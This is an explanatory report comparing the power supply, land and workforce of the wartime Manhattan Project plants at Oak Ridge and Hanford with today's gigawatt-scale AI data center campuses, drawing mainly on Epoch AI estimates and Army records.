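# Power, land and workforce: the Manhattan Project plants compared with gigawatt AI campuses

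## The plants, the campuses and how to compare them

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Physicists designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico, but the nuclear material for them came from factories in Tennessee and Washington State. By the end of the war the Army had spent about $2.2 billion on those factories, towns for their workers, and research, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project (2010).

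Technology companies are now building very large industrial sites filled with computer chips for artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that investment in them could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, and describes the buildout as comparable in scale to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project.

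### The wartime plants

Two of the three main plants, Y-12 and K-25, enriched uranium in separate valleys of the Clinton Engineer Works, the reservation that the Army acquired in east Tennessee late in 1942. The town on the reservation was later named Oak Ridge. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) needed for a bomb. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work on an industrial scale, and the Army paid for more than one.

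Y-12 separated uranium-235 with magnets. Its machines, called calutrons, turned a uranium compound into a beam of ions and bent the beam in a magnetic field. Lighter atoms follow a tighter curve than heavier ones, as the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge* explains, so the uranium-235 could be collected separately. The material went through two rounds, first in large "Alpha" machines and then in smaller "Beta" ones. The Boston engineering firm Stone & Webster broke ground on February 18, 1943, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran the plant. The magnet coils in the first set of calutrons shorted out, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, shut the set down in December 1943. By the end of February 1944, the second set had produced about 200 grams of uranium at 12 percent uranium-235, which was enough for samples and for feeding the Beta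 machines but well short of what a weapon required. Y-12's wartime separation work lasted until December 1946, according to the dates in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12's history in brief and the early 1980s* (2011).

K-25 used gaseous diffusion. Pumps drove uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly more readily than the heavier ones. One pass achieves very little, so the plant had to be big enough to put the gas through more than 3,000 steps, the figure given in the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The Kellex Corporation, a company set up for the purpose, designed the plant, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals agreed in January 1943 to operate it, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation of the Uranium Isotopes by Gaseous Diffusion*. Construction began that summer, before anyone could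 make an adequate barrier. Groves and his advisers soon cut the plant's task from producing finished bomb material to producing feed for Y-12. Sections of K-25 were working by the spring of 1945, and the plant enriched uranium until 1987.

A smaller plant nearby, S-50, first enriched the uranium slightly, using heat in thousands of tall columns. The plants worked as a chain. Uranium left S-50 at up to 0.9 percent uranium-235, left K-25 at 1.1, 7 or 23 percent as more of that plant came into use, and left Y-12 at up to 90 percent, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. Los Alamos made it into the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. The electricity or labor used by any one plant is therefore only part of what that bomb required.

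Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium, an element that barely exists in nature. It also started with uranium, but did not need to separate the isotopes first. Workers loaded small uranium slugs in aluminum cans into a pile, the wartime word for a nuclear reactor. The pile was a 1,200-ton mass of graphite with 2,004 tubes running through it. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* describes how uranium-235 atoms split and released neutrons, and how uranium-238 atoms absorbed some of these and became uranium-239, which decayed through neptunium-239 into plutonium-239. Trains then carried the slugs to chemical plants some miles away, which dissolved them and extracted the plutonium. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the piles and chemical plants for the Army, after testing the method on X-10, a small pilot pile in Tennessee. The first of Hanford's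 three piles received its fuel on September 13, 1944, and reached full power in February 1945, according to the chronology in the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. Its plutonium went into the Trinity test in New Mexico and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

### The AI campuses

An AI campus is one or more neighboring data center buildings that a company runs as a single site and fills with chips for AI. Epoch AI counts buildings as one campus if they share a hardware owner or facility operator, and they are usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The chips sit in rows of cabinets called racks. A common rack from the chipmaker Nvidia is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 of these chips, which together use more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly use a tenth of that. Air cannot remove the heat of an AI rack from so small a space, so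 most of the new buildings pump liquid through metal plates on the chips to carry the heat to machines outdoors.

The chips are used for training and serving. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months, until the model does well on its training material. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, which would keep a 2024 iPad Pro busy for some 400,000 years. Serving means running the finished model to answer its users. Both take in mostly electricity and data, and both produce data. Hanford and Oak Ridge had to ship small quantities of a physical product to Los Alamos. A campus can send its output by cable in a fraction of a second, even across an ocean, so developers can build far from their customers, wherever they find enough power.

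Six sites recur in the comparison with the wartime plants.

| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Meta Hyperion | Holly Ridge, Louisiana | Meta | Meta |
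| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI |

Owner and user are often different companies, and the user can change while the building stays the same. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* notes that a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users for that site, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Hyperion, which is still under construction, is the simplest case because Meta owns the chips and will use them itself.

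Some of these names can refer to more than one thing. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites that Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, described as spread over three states. Albergotti reported that a million Amazon chips were in use for Claude in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business as putting the number in Indiana at about 500,000 that same month, so using the project's figure for the campus would double its chip count. Microsoft has Fairwater sites in both Wisconsin and Atlanta. "K-25" can mean the U-shaped main building, the whole plant area around it or, in the Army's own Manhattan District history, the entire gaseous diffusion project.

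### What an outsider can learn

Epoch AI calls the popular analogy between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because a project on the scale of today's campuses is much harder to keep secret. But K-25 was the largest building in the world at the time, and many Manhattan Project workers learned what the project was making only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Either something other than scale makes secrecy harder today, or the two cases involve different secrets.

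To find out which, it helps to consider electricity, heat, land and workers one at a time. Each leaves signatures, which are physical traces of a facility that an outsider can observe. A farmer at the fence, an engineer at the power utility and a foreign intelligence officer see different things, and today anyone with the money can order a satellite photograph. Some signatures show only that a facility exists, others show how large it is, and very few show what it is for. We therefore need to establish which of these quantities make a facility conspicuous, to whom, and whether they reveal its existence, size or purpose.

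### Comparing like with like

Comparing the plants with the campuses requires figures that measure the same thing, which published comparisons often lack. The basic unit is the megawatt (MW), a rate of energy use. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly what a million US homes draw on average.

Capacity is the most power a site can take. Average draw is its mean power use over a period such as a year, and it is always lower. Epoch AI's illustration for Stargate Abilene confuses the two by equating the campus with Seattle. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of 1 GW, whereas the 1.2 GW that Crusoe plans for Abilene is capacity. AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so Abilene would draw between 0.7 and just under 1 GW over the year, somewhat less than Seattle. The error is small here, but it would be larger if someone compared a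 wartime plant's average consumption with the announced capacity of a campus only partly in use.

IT power is the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), for which Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless there is better evidence. Engineers more often quote ordinary PUE, which is based on average consumption over a period and tends to be a little lower because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power when two of its buildings were operating. Comparing the 288 MW with another site's IT power would overstate Abilene's hardware by 40 percent.

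The chips account for even less of the power. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for a typical Nvidia system, a campus with 1,000 MW of facility power has about 714 MW for IT equipment. Of that, 627 MW goes to servers, and roughly 410 MW reaches the AI processors inside them. Facility power is the right figure to compare with a wartime plant's supply, which also had to run everything on the premises.

A site's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power. Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity, because its Amazon chips perform fewer operations per watt.

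Reactor output is given in thermal megawatts (MWt), which measure heat. DuPont designed each Hanford pile to produce 250,000 kilowatts, or 250 MWt, of heat from its uranium. That is about three-quarters of the heat from the computers at Colossus 1, which have 340 MW of IT power, since nearly all the electricity a computer takes in leaves it as heat. The 250 MWt does not measure the electricity a pile took from the power lines, for instance to drive its water pumps.

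A campus figure also needs a date and a status. Epoch AI credited Colossus 2 with 946 MW of IT power in August 2026 and 1,246 MW in a later ranking. For Hyperion, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a planned 5 GW of IT capacity for the finished site, about three times what Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts for early 2028.

Land comparisons depend on which boundaries are used. The Clinton Engineer Works covered some 59,000 acres, most of it neither factory nor town. The K-25 area within it took up about 5,000 acres, and the main building covered about 43. Hyperion's original site is 2,250 acres, and Meta has bought roughly 1,400 more next door, according to *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (Goldman, 2026). The original Hyperion site is about one twenty-sixth the size of the Clinton reservation,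 but about 52 times the size of K-25's main building. A reservation should be compared with all the land an owner controls, a fenced site with another fenced site, and a building's footprint with other building footprints.

Head counts can mislead when they cover different lengths of time. The Army and DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 workers for Hanford between 1943 and 1945, but the construction camp held nearly 50,000 at its peak in late 1944, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Many recruits had disliked the place and left. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, or about one for every 33 people recruited for Hanford and one for every 17 in the camp at its peak. The peak is a much closer match for a single month's crew.

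## Electricity at the wartime plants

The need for electricity was the main reason the uranium plants were built in Tennessee. When the Army began looking for land in 1942, it hoped to put all the major plants on one site and expected them to need between 100 and 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, already ran hydroelectric dams in the region and could supply that much. According to the Manhattan District, the load at the Clinton Engineer Works alone peaked at 298 MW in August 1945, nearly twice the top of the Army's estimate.

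That figure comes from the Manhattan District's internal history, a 36-volume work that Groves commissioned in late 1944. The history covers the plants' power supply in great detail, but it mixes actual consumption with design estimates and forecasts. Engineers' forecasts of K-25's eventual demand can differ a good deal from the power it was using when the war ended.

### K-25's pumps

K-25 needed electricity mainly to move gas. At each stage, a pump fed uranium hexafluoride to a barrier. Half of the gas passed through, very slightly enriched in uranium-235, and a second pump moved it to the next stage up. The other half went back to the stage below. Gas loses pressure as it crosses a barrier, so the plant had to compress it again at every stage. Much of the uranium went back and forth many times before it reached the top.

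The number of stages follows from a rule the chemist Thomas Graham found in 1829. Gases escape through very small holes at rates inversely proportional to the square root of their molecular weights. A molecule of uranium hexafluoride weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. The square root of 352/349 is about 1.0043, so the lighter molecules pass through the barrier only 0.43 percent faster. K-25's designers chose a product with 36.6 percent uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium, they had to raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about eightyfold, and it takes just over 1,000 multiplications by 1.0043 to reach 80.

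A plant with perfect barriers would need at least a thousand stages even if it never delivered any product. A working plant needs many more, and the Manhattan District counted 2,892 in K-25's main building. The 2,622 stages above the point where the uranium entered did the enriching, and the 270 below it recovered more uranium-235 from gas leaving as waste. K-27, an annex the Army authorized in March 1945, added 540 stages. This brought the total to 3,432, which explains why some accounts give K-25 more than 3,000.

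The stages and their cooling systems used some 8,700 pumps. For K-25, the designers estimated a total electrical load of 193 MW.

### Why K-25 had its own power station

K-25 could tolerate a broken pump much better than a brief power interruption. Operators could take a group of six stages, or a whole section of the building, out of the chain while the rest kept running. But engineers expected the entire plant to shut down if the power failed for more than a small fraction of a second. Every stage depended on steady flows and pressures in its neighbors, and planners estimated that restoring the balance would take several days, during which the plant would produce nothing.

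Reliability alone might have justified a dedicated station, but K-25 also needed a kind of electricity that TVA did not sell. American utilities supply alternating current at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and the speed of an ordinary alternating-current motor depends on that frequency. Construction of the station began before mechanical engineers knew how fast the plant's compressors would have to turn. According to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area*, electrical engineers therefore built a station that could vary its output between 45 and 65 hertz and also supply constant power at 60 and 120 hertz. Operators could adjust the compressors' speed by changing the frequency. In the end, every section of K-25 could run at 60 hertz except one, which ran at 120, but the variable supply had allowed construction to go ahead a year or more before anyone could know that.

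The station's three coal-fired boilers made steam for 14 turbine generators with a combined rating of 238 MW, 45 MW more than the plant's design load. By comparison, TVA's nearby Norris Dam has a capacity of 132 MW. A storage yard held up to 250,000 tons of coal, enough to run the station at full output for nearly three months if it burned about a pound per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable assumption for a good plant of the period.

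Contractors began preparing the site for K-25's power station in June 1943 and started on the building for the diffusion stages in September, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first turbine was in service by April 15, 1944, eleven months before K-25 began producing enriched uranium. Atomic Archive describes the finished station as the largest steam-electric plant in the world. The Manhattan District claimed only that nobody had built a larger one in a single operation.

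K-25 got electricity from TVA as well as from its own station. A line from TVA's network reached the area in October 1943 and supplied power for construction and testing. A second line, from Fort Loudoun Dam, became necessary in 1944 because of S-50, which heated its columns with steam. The Army built S-50 next to the K-25 station to use the station's boilers, but steam sent to S-50 could not drive the station's turbines. TVA replaced the lost electricity through the new line, which it finished in December 1944 after about four months' work. Under its contract with the Army, TVA could also take surplus electricity from the K-25 station and deduct the cost of generating it from Clinton's bill.

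### Magnets, vacuum and silver at Y-12

Y-12 used more electricity than K-25, although it had far fewer moving parts. Its calutrons relied on very large electromagnets, whose coils needed current whenever the machines were separating uranium. Resistance in the coils turned much of the energy into heat. Pumps kept the steel tanks between the magnets close to a vacuum, because air molecules would have knocked the uranium ions off their paths. An ion source in each tank produced the beam, and a high voltage accelerated the ions.

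In the early calutron design, the ion source was at ground voltage. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who developed the calutron, found that a source at a high positive voltage used power more efficiently and caused fewer insulator failures, according to Atomic Archive. The change also let engineers put more than one beam in a tank, so they could separate more uranium with the same magnet.

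Y-12 remained a large electricity customer despite Lawrence's improvements to individual machines, because it had so many of them. At the end of 1942, Lawrence, Groves and Stone & Webster were already planning a plant with 500 tanks, and the Army later extended it. When the plant started up in late 1943, its magnets were so strong that they pulled some of the first tanks out of line, one of several early faults that Atomic Archive lists.

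Magnets of this size required a great deal of conductive metal. Copper was the normal choice, but munitions factories needed it for shells and cartridges. The Army therefore borrowed well over 10,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and had manufacturers make it into magnet windings and the heavy bars that carried current around the plant. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, so the substitution did not reduce the magnets' performance. Nearly all of the silver eventually went back to the Treasury. The program was large enough that the Manhattan District gave it a separate volume in its history of Y-12.

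Y-12's load began at about 4 MW in 1943 and grew quickly as more calutrons came into use. From November 1943 to the end of July 1945, the plant used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, a total that the physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, took from the Army's monthly records. Reed compares this with the Hiroshima bomb, which released about a hundredth as much energy. The plant's average load over those 21 months was 104 MW, but by the summer of 1945 the Army was setting aside about twice that for Y-12.

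### Water pumps at Hanford

Hanford's piles released a lot of heat but generated no electricity. DuPont had designed them to make plutonium as quickly as possible, with river water carrying the heat away. The water left the piles hot but not boiling, so it was of little use for driving a turbine. Hanford therefore had to get its electricity from outside.

Much of that electricity was used to pump water. Pumps lifted it from the Columbia River to a reservoir and a filter plant, and more pumps forced the treated water through the tubes of each pile. The Manhattan District also describes equipment for removing dissolved gases and minerals from the water and for refrigerating it. Elsewhere on the site, the chemical plants and the machines that shaped uranium into slugs also needed electricity.

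Planners wanted about 100 MW of electricity for Hanford, roughly a third of the load that Clinton eventually reached. Hanford's three piles were designed to produce 750 MW of heat, more than seven times the site's planned electricity supply. This heat came from splitting uranium atoms, whereas K-25 and Y-12 got nearly all their energy from a power station. Electricity use is therefore a poor guide to how much bomb material a wartime plant could make, unless the production method is known.

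A power failure would also have been more serious at Hanford than at K-25, which would have lost some days of production. Uranium slugs go on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a pile that lost its cooling water could suffer permanent damage. Hanford's engineers had to keep emergency water tanks ready in case the pumps stopped.

### How much Clinton used

The Clinton site lay next to an existing transmission line between Norris Dam and the generating stations at Watts Bar, but at first it drew power only from small local lines. In the spring of 1943 TVA and Stone & Webster cut the Norris-Watts Bar line and ran both ends about 3.6 miles to a new substation near Y-12, so that power could reach the plant from either direction. Y-12's expansion soon required another supply, so TVA built a line from Fort Loudoun Dam, 14 miles to the south, in the first half of 1944. A later line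 from Fort Loudoun to K-25 brought the number of supplies to four.

By mid-1945 these four supplies and their substations could deliver about 310 MW. The Manhattan District divided the total among the parts of the site according to the loads it expected by the end of the year.

| Part of the Clinton Engineer Works | Estimated load (MW) |
|---|---|
| Y-12 and its extensions | 200 |
| K-25 | 80 |
| Town of Oak Ridge | 23 |
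| S-50 | 6 |
| Clinton Laboratories (site of the X-10 pile) | 1 |
| Total | 310 |

The 6 MW figure for S-50 understates the plant's energy use, because most of its energy arrived as steam. From October 1943 to the end of 1946, only about 7 percent of the electricity distributed at Clinton went to the town of Oak Ridge. An AI campus has no equivalent to this share, because its workers live elsewhere and pay their own electricity bills. TVA treated the town and plants as a single customer, its second largest, so its accounts could show how much electricity the site used but not what the plants used it for.

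Consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average draw of 269 MW over the month's 744 hours. The summary at the front of the same Manhattan District volume gives 300 million kilowatt-hours for that month, which would require an average of 403 MW. The site's recorded peak was only 298 MW, so this report uses the lower figure.

The average load of 269 MW was about 87 percent of the 310 MW that the lines could deliver, above the usual 60 to 80 percent for AI data centers. A high percentage makes sense for plants that ran day and night, especially K-25, which could hardly stop at all.

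The 310 MW came entirely from TVA, through four supplies. The K-25 power station added another 238 MW, bringing Clinton's nominal supply to almost 550 MW. The actual supply was lower because S-50 was taking some of the station's steam.

It is harder to tell whether the 200 million kilowatt-hours for August include electricity that the K-25 station generated. The Manhattan District gives the figure as consumption for the entire works, and its totals for later periods explicitly add power generated on the site to power received from TVA, which suggests that the August figure includes both. But TVA charged $623,267 for August 1945, enough to buy between 190 and 207 million kilowatt-hours at the prices Clinton was paying in December 1946. TVA could therefore have supplied practically the whole August total alone. Either the station contributed very little that month, perhaps because S-50 still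 needed steam, or the total leaves out its output.

K-25 probably used much less power than its design load of 193 MW, which helps to decide between these explanations. In December 1946, everything at Clinton outside the town used 143.9 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 193 MW. That covered K-25, the new K-27 annex and whatever was still running at Y-12 and the laboratories. K-27 alone had an estimated normal load of about 120 MW. If it was running anywhere near that level, K-25 cannot have been using much more than the 80 MW in the table. If K-25 had been drawing its full design load while Y-12 drew 200 MW, the two would have needed 393 MW, far above the recorded peak, and some of the power would have to be missing from the total.

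With K-25 drawing about 80 MW in August 1945, the loads at Clinton add up to roughly the recorded peak without any unrecorded supply. The August total therefore most likely covers the whole site, including any power the K-25 station generated. This is an inference from bills and estimates, and a month of K-25's meter readings could overturn it. If the total did leave out the station's output, Clinton's average draw would have been at most 507 MW instead of 269 MW, and that assumes the station ran at full output all month.

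### The claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of US electricity

Many accounts of Oak Ridge give a far larger figure. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that the Clinton works used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Several editions of a Department of Energy booklet on the Manhattan Project repeated the claim and credited it to Nichols. People probably kept repeating the figure partly because Nichols was in a position to know it.

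Reed found the claim improbable and checked it against government statistics. From 1943 to 1945 the United States generated an average of 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 22.7 billion a month. Clinton used 200 million in its peak month, about 0.9 percent of that monthly average. Nichols's figure was therefore about 16 times too high, even for the peak month.

The uncertainty over the K-25 station makes little difference to Clinton's share of national generation. At full output throughout August, the station would have generated 177 million kilowatt-hours. Adding all of that to Clinton's total would bring its share to about 1.7 percent, far below the 14 percent that Nichols claimed.

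TVA's capacity also rules out the claim. One-seventh of the country's average generation was about 4,400 MW, but all of TVA's power plants together had a capacity of 2,507 MW in August 1945. TVA could not have delivered 4,400 MW to Oak Ridge even if it had cut off all its other customers, which included cities, other factories and one customer even larger than Clinton.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Clinton's share of TVA's capacity. The lines could deliver 310 MW to Clinton, about one-eighth of TVA's 2,507 MW. But TVA had grown quickly from 1,493 MW in November 1942, and when its capacity passed 2,170 MW, 310 MW was exactly one-seventh of the total. Nichols could easily have arrived at his fraction by comparing Clinton's planned supply with a slightly outdated figure for TVA. Reed presents this explanation as speculation, and there is no direct evidence for it, but it requires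 only a small error of memory.

A load that hardly registered nationally was still a serious matter for TVA, which had to build new lines for it.

### From megawatts to gigawatts

The Army was preparing for a much larger load when the war ended. In April 1945 its planners forecast a demand of 455 MW at Clinton by early 1946, mostly because of K-27. TVA and the Army agreed on several new lines and substations, at a cost to TVA of about $2 million. After Japan surrendered, the Army cut production, and in September TVA and the Army abandoned the parts of the plan that K-27 did not need. Y-12's consumption dropped steeply at the end of the war.

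In December 1946, Clinton as a whole still received or generated 159.5 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 214 MW, or about four-fifths of the wartime peak. The gaseous diffusion plants were using much of the power that Y-12 no longer used. Postwar assessments found gaseous diffusion the most productive and economical way to enrich uranium, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center. S-50 had already closed in September 1945.

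Diffusion was more economical than the alternatives, but it still meant pumping gas through thousands of stages, and making more enriched uranium took more electricity. During the 1950s the government expanded the diffusion works at Oak Ridge and built two more plants, at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio. These plants needed gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is more than three times Clinton's peak wartime load and more than four times the capacity of the K-25 power station.

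By 1960 Oak Ridge depended on an outside supplier, TVA, for a significant part of the electricity it used for enrichment. The compressors no longer needed a variable supply because engineers had long since settled their speeds. By 1967 workers had removed the equipment from the K-25 station's boiler house and turbine room. The empty buildings stood until 1995.

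## Electricity at the AI campuses

The postwar diffusion plants needed gigawatts of electricity in the 1950s, and individual AI campuses reached that level in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that two campuses had more than 1 GW of IT power at the end of November.

### From one chip to a campus

Each of Abilene's eight buildings holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips and has 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 2.06 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself uses about 1.2 kilowatts. The other processors, memory and network parts in its server raise this to 1.8 kilowatts, and IT equipment elsewhere in the building accounts for the rest.

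A rack of 72 chips needs about 130 kW, and each building holds just under 700 racks. Cooling and other overheads raise the building's total need to about 147 MW. Epoch AI chose that figure after comparing six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW. The campus therefore needs nearly 3 kW for each 1.2-kW chip. Eight such buildings need 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe planned.

A single Abilene building uses about as much electricity as the wartime Y-12 plant did. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the building would average between 88 and 118 MW, compared with Y-12's average of 104 MW from November 1943 to July 1945.

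When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it calculates the IT power with a short formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For example, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, described Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX reported that the first group of chips has about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", or 1.91 kilowatts per processor. Multiplying 210 MW by 1.14 gives an IT power of 239 MW. With Epoch AI's standard peak PUE of 1.4, facility power would be about 335 MW.

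That is already more than the 310 MW that TVA's lines could deliver to Clinton. Epoch AI believes the first group was running in October 2025, less than eight months after contractors began clearing land beside an existing building. The calculation assumes that SpaceX used "compute power" to mean the power of the servers. If it meant all the IT equipment, 239 MW is 14 percent too high.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

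New Carlisle was the largest campus on November 6, 2026, with 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, making it the largest.

| Site | Latest IT power (MW) | Approximate facility power (MW) | Projected IT power (MW) |
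|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,740 | 1,531 in early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,240 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,180 | No further growth |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 440 | 2,263 in 2028 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 480 | No projection |
| Hyperion | 0 | 0 | 1,632 in 2028 |

The facility figure for Abilene is eight times 147 MW. The other facility figures are IT power multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon and Microsoft and by 1.4 for SpaceXAI, so they are rougher than the IT figures. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined facility power of 20.4 GW, compared with a peak demand of about 11 GW in New York City.

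About 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. The range for Colossus 2 overlaps most of this, so the order of the top two campuses could easily be wrong. Abilene's figure is firmer because Oracle told investors in September that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW per building.

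Miscounting the buildings in use can make a campus's total power figure wrong even when the figure for each building is accurate. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four working buildings and 0.6 GW of facility power at Abilene. Five days later, a post from Oracle implied that only two were running, so the published total had been twice the real one. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction.

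Projections are less certain still, because companies change their plans. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025), Epoch AI projected that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, with four buildings of around a gigawatt each. Microsoft has since redesigned much of the site. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, one building was running in July 2026, a second should follow in early 2027, and nine more should be ready by May 2028. The projected 2,263 MW of IT power implies about 2.7 GW of facility power and an average draw between 1.6 and 2.2 GW. Los Angeles averages 2.4 GW, so the 2025 article's title no longer holds.

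The Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data are much smaller. *AI data centers updates* lists 170 MW of IT power for Huawei's Horinger site and 197 MW for its Wuhu site. In early November, Horinger had 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips perform fewer operations per watt. With a peak PUE of 1.4, Horinger would need about 238 MW, the rated capacity of K-25's power station.

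### How fast the record is rising

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Axel Campos and Ben Cottier's analysis for Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle had 398 MW in June 2025, when it became the largest site by computing capacity, and Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW in November 2026. That threefold increase in 17 months is consistent with the trend, since it equals a doubling about every ten months.

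Computing capacity is growing faster than power. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while power grows 2.3-fold. Better chips explain the difference. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which matches the roughly 40 percent annual improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports.

If the trend continued, the record would reach about 4.3 GW of IT power by May 2028. The largest projection in Epoch AI's November ranking is 2.3 GW, for Fairwater Wisconsin. Growth may be about to slow, or the 2028 record holder may be missing from the ranking because Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started. Colossus 2 went from bare land to 946 MW in under 16 months, so a site could still be started and built in time.

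SpaceX's plans make a slowdown look less likely. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again* (November 2026) that the company had 3.6 GW under construction at several sites and was aiming for about 13 GW in 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had identified sites for more than 9 GW of this. These totals cover the whole company, so they give little indication of how large any one campus will be.

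Clinton's power supply grew more slowly than Colossus 2's. Y-12 broke ground in February 1943, and more than two years later, in mid-1945, TVA's lines could deliver 310 MW.

### New Carlisle and Clinton

New Carlisle is convenient to compare with Clinton because it relies mainly on a utility, as Clinton did. Multiplying its 1,037 MW of IT power by Amazon's peak PUE of 1.2 gives 1,244 MW of facility power. That is four times the 310 MW that Clinton could take from TVA, or 2.3 times Clinton's nominal supply including the 238 MW K-25 station. Epoch AI's margin of error for IT power puts the campus at between about three and nearly six times Clinton's TVA supply.

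Comparing average draw gives a similar result. New Carlisle would draw about 750 to 1,000 MW at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, roughly three or four times the 269 MW that Clinton averaged in August 1945, its busiest month.

The comparison reverses when we measure each site's power use against the whole country's. Epoch AI puts the current American total at around 500 GW. This is an average output, since Epoch AI's national figures come from the electricity that countries generated in 2024, although it calls the total "total power capacity" in one place. American power stations could produce more than twice as much if they all ran at once. The average output equals about 4,380 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 16 times the annual average for 1943 to 1945.

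| | Clinton, August 1945 | New Carlisle, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply capacity | 310 MW from TVA | 1,244 MW |
| Average draw | 269 MW | 750 to 1,000 MW |
| Average US generation | 31 GW | 500 GW |
| Share of US generation | 0.9% | 0.15% to 0.2% |

Even if New Carlisle ran at full capacity all year, it would use a quarter of one percent of the country's electricity. Clinton's share was four to six times New Carlisle's probable share today.

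To match Clinton's 0.9 percent, a campus would have to draw about 4.4 GW on average, which would require 5.5 to 7.3 GW of facility power if it ran at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Of the six campuses, only Hyperion is planned on that scale. Its eventual 5 GW of IT power would need about 6 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, and at the same 60 to 80 percent of capacity the campus would draw 3.6 to 4.8 GW on average.

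The AI industry as a whole passed Clinton's share some time ago. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that all AI data centers in the United States used around 5 GW, or 1 percent of the national total. That estimate was probably too low, since two months later Epoch AI put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW for the end of 2025. It expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

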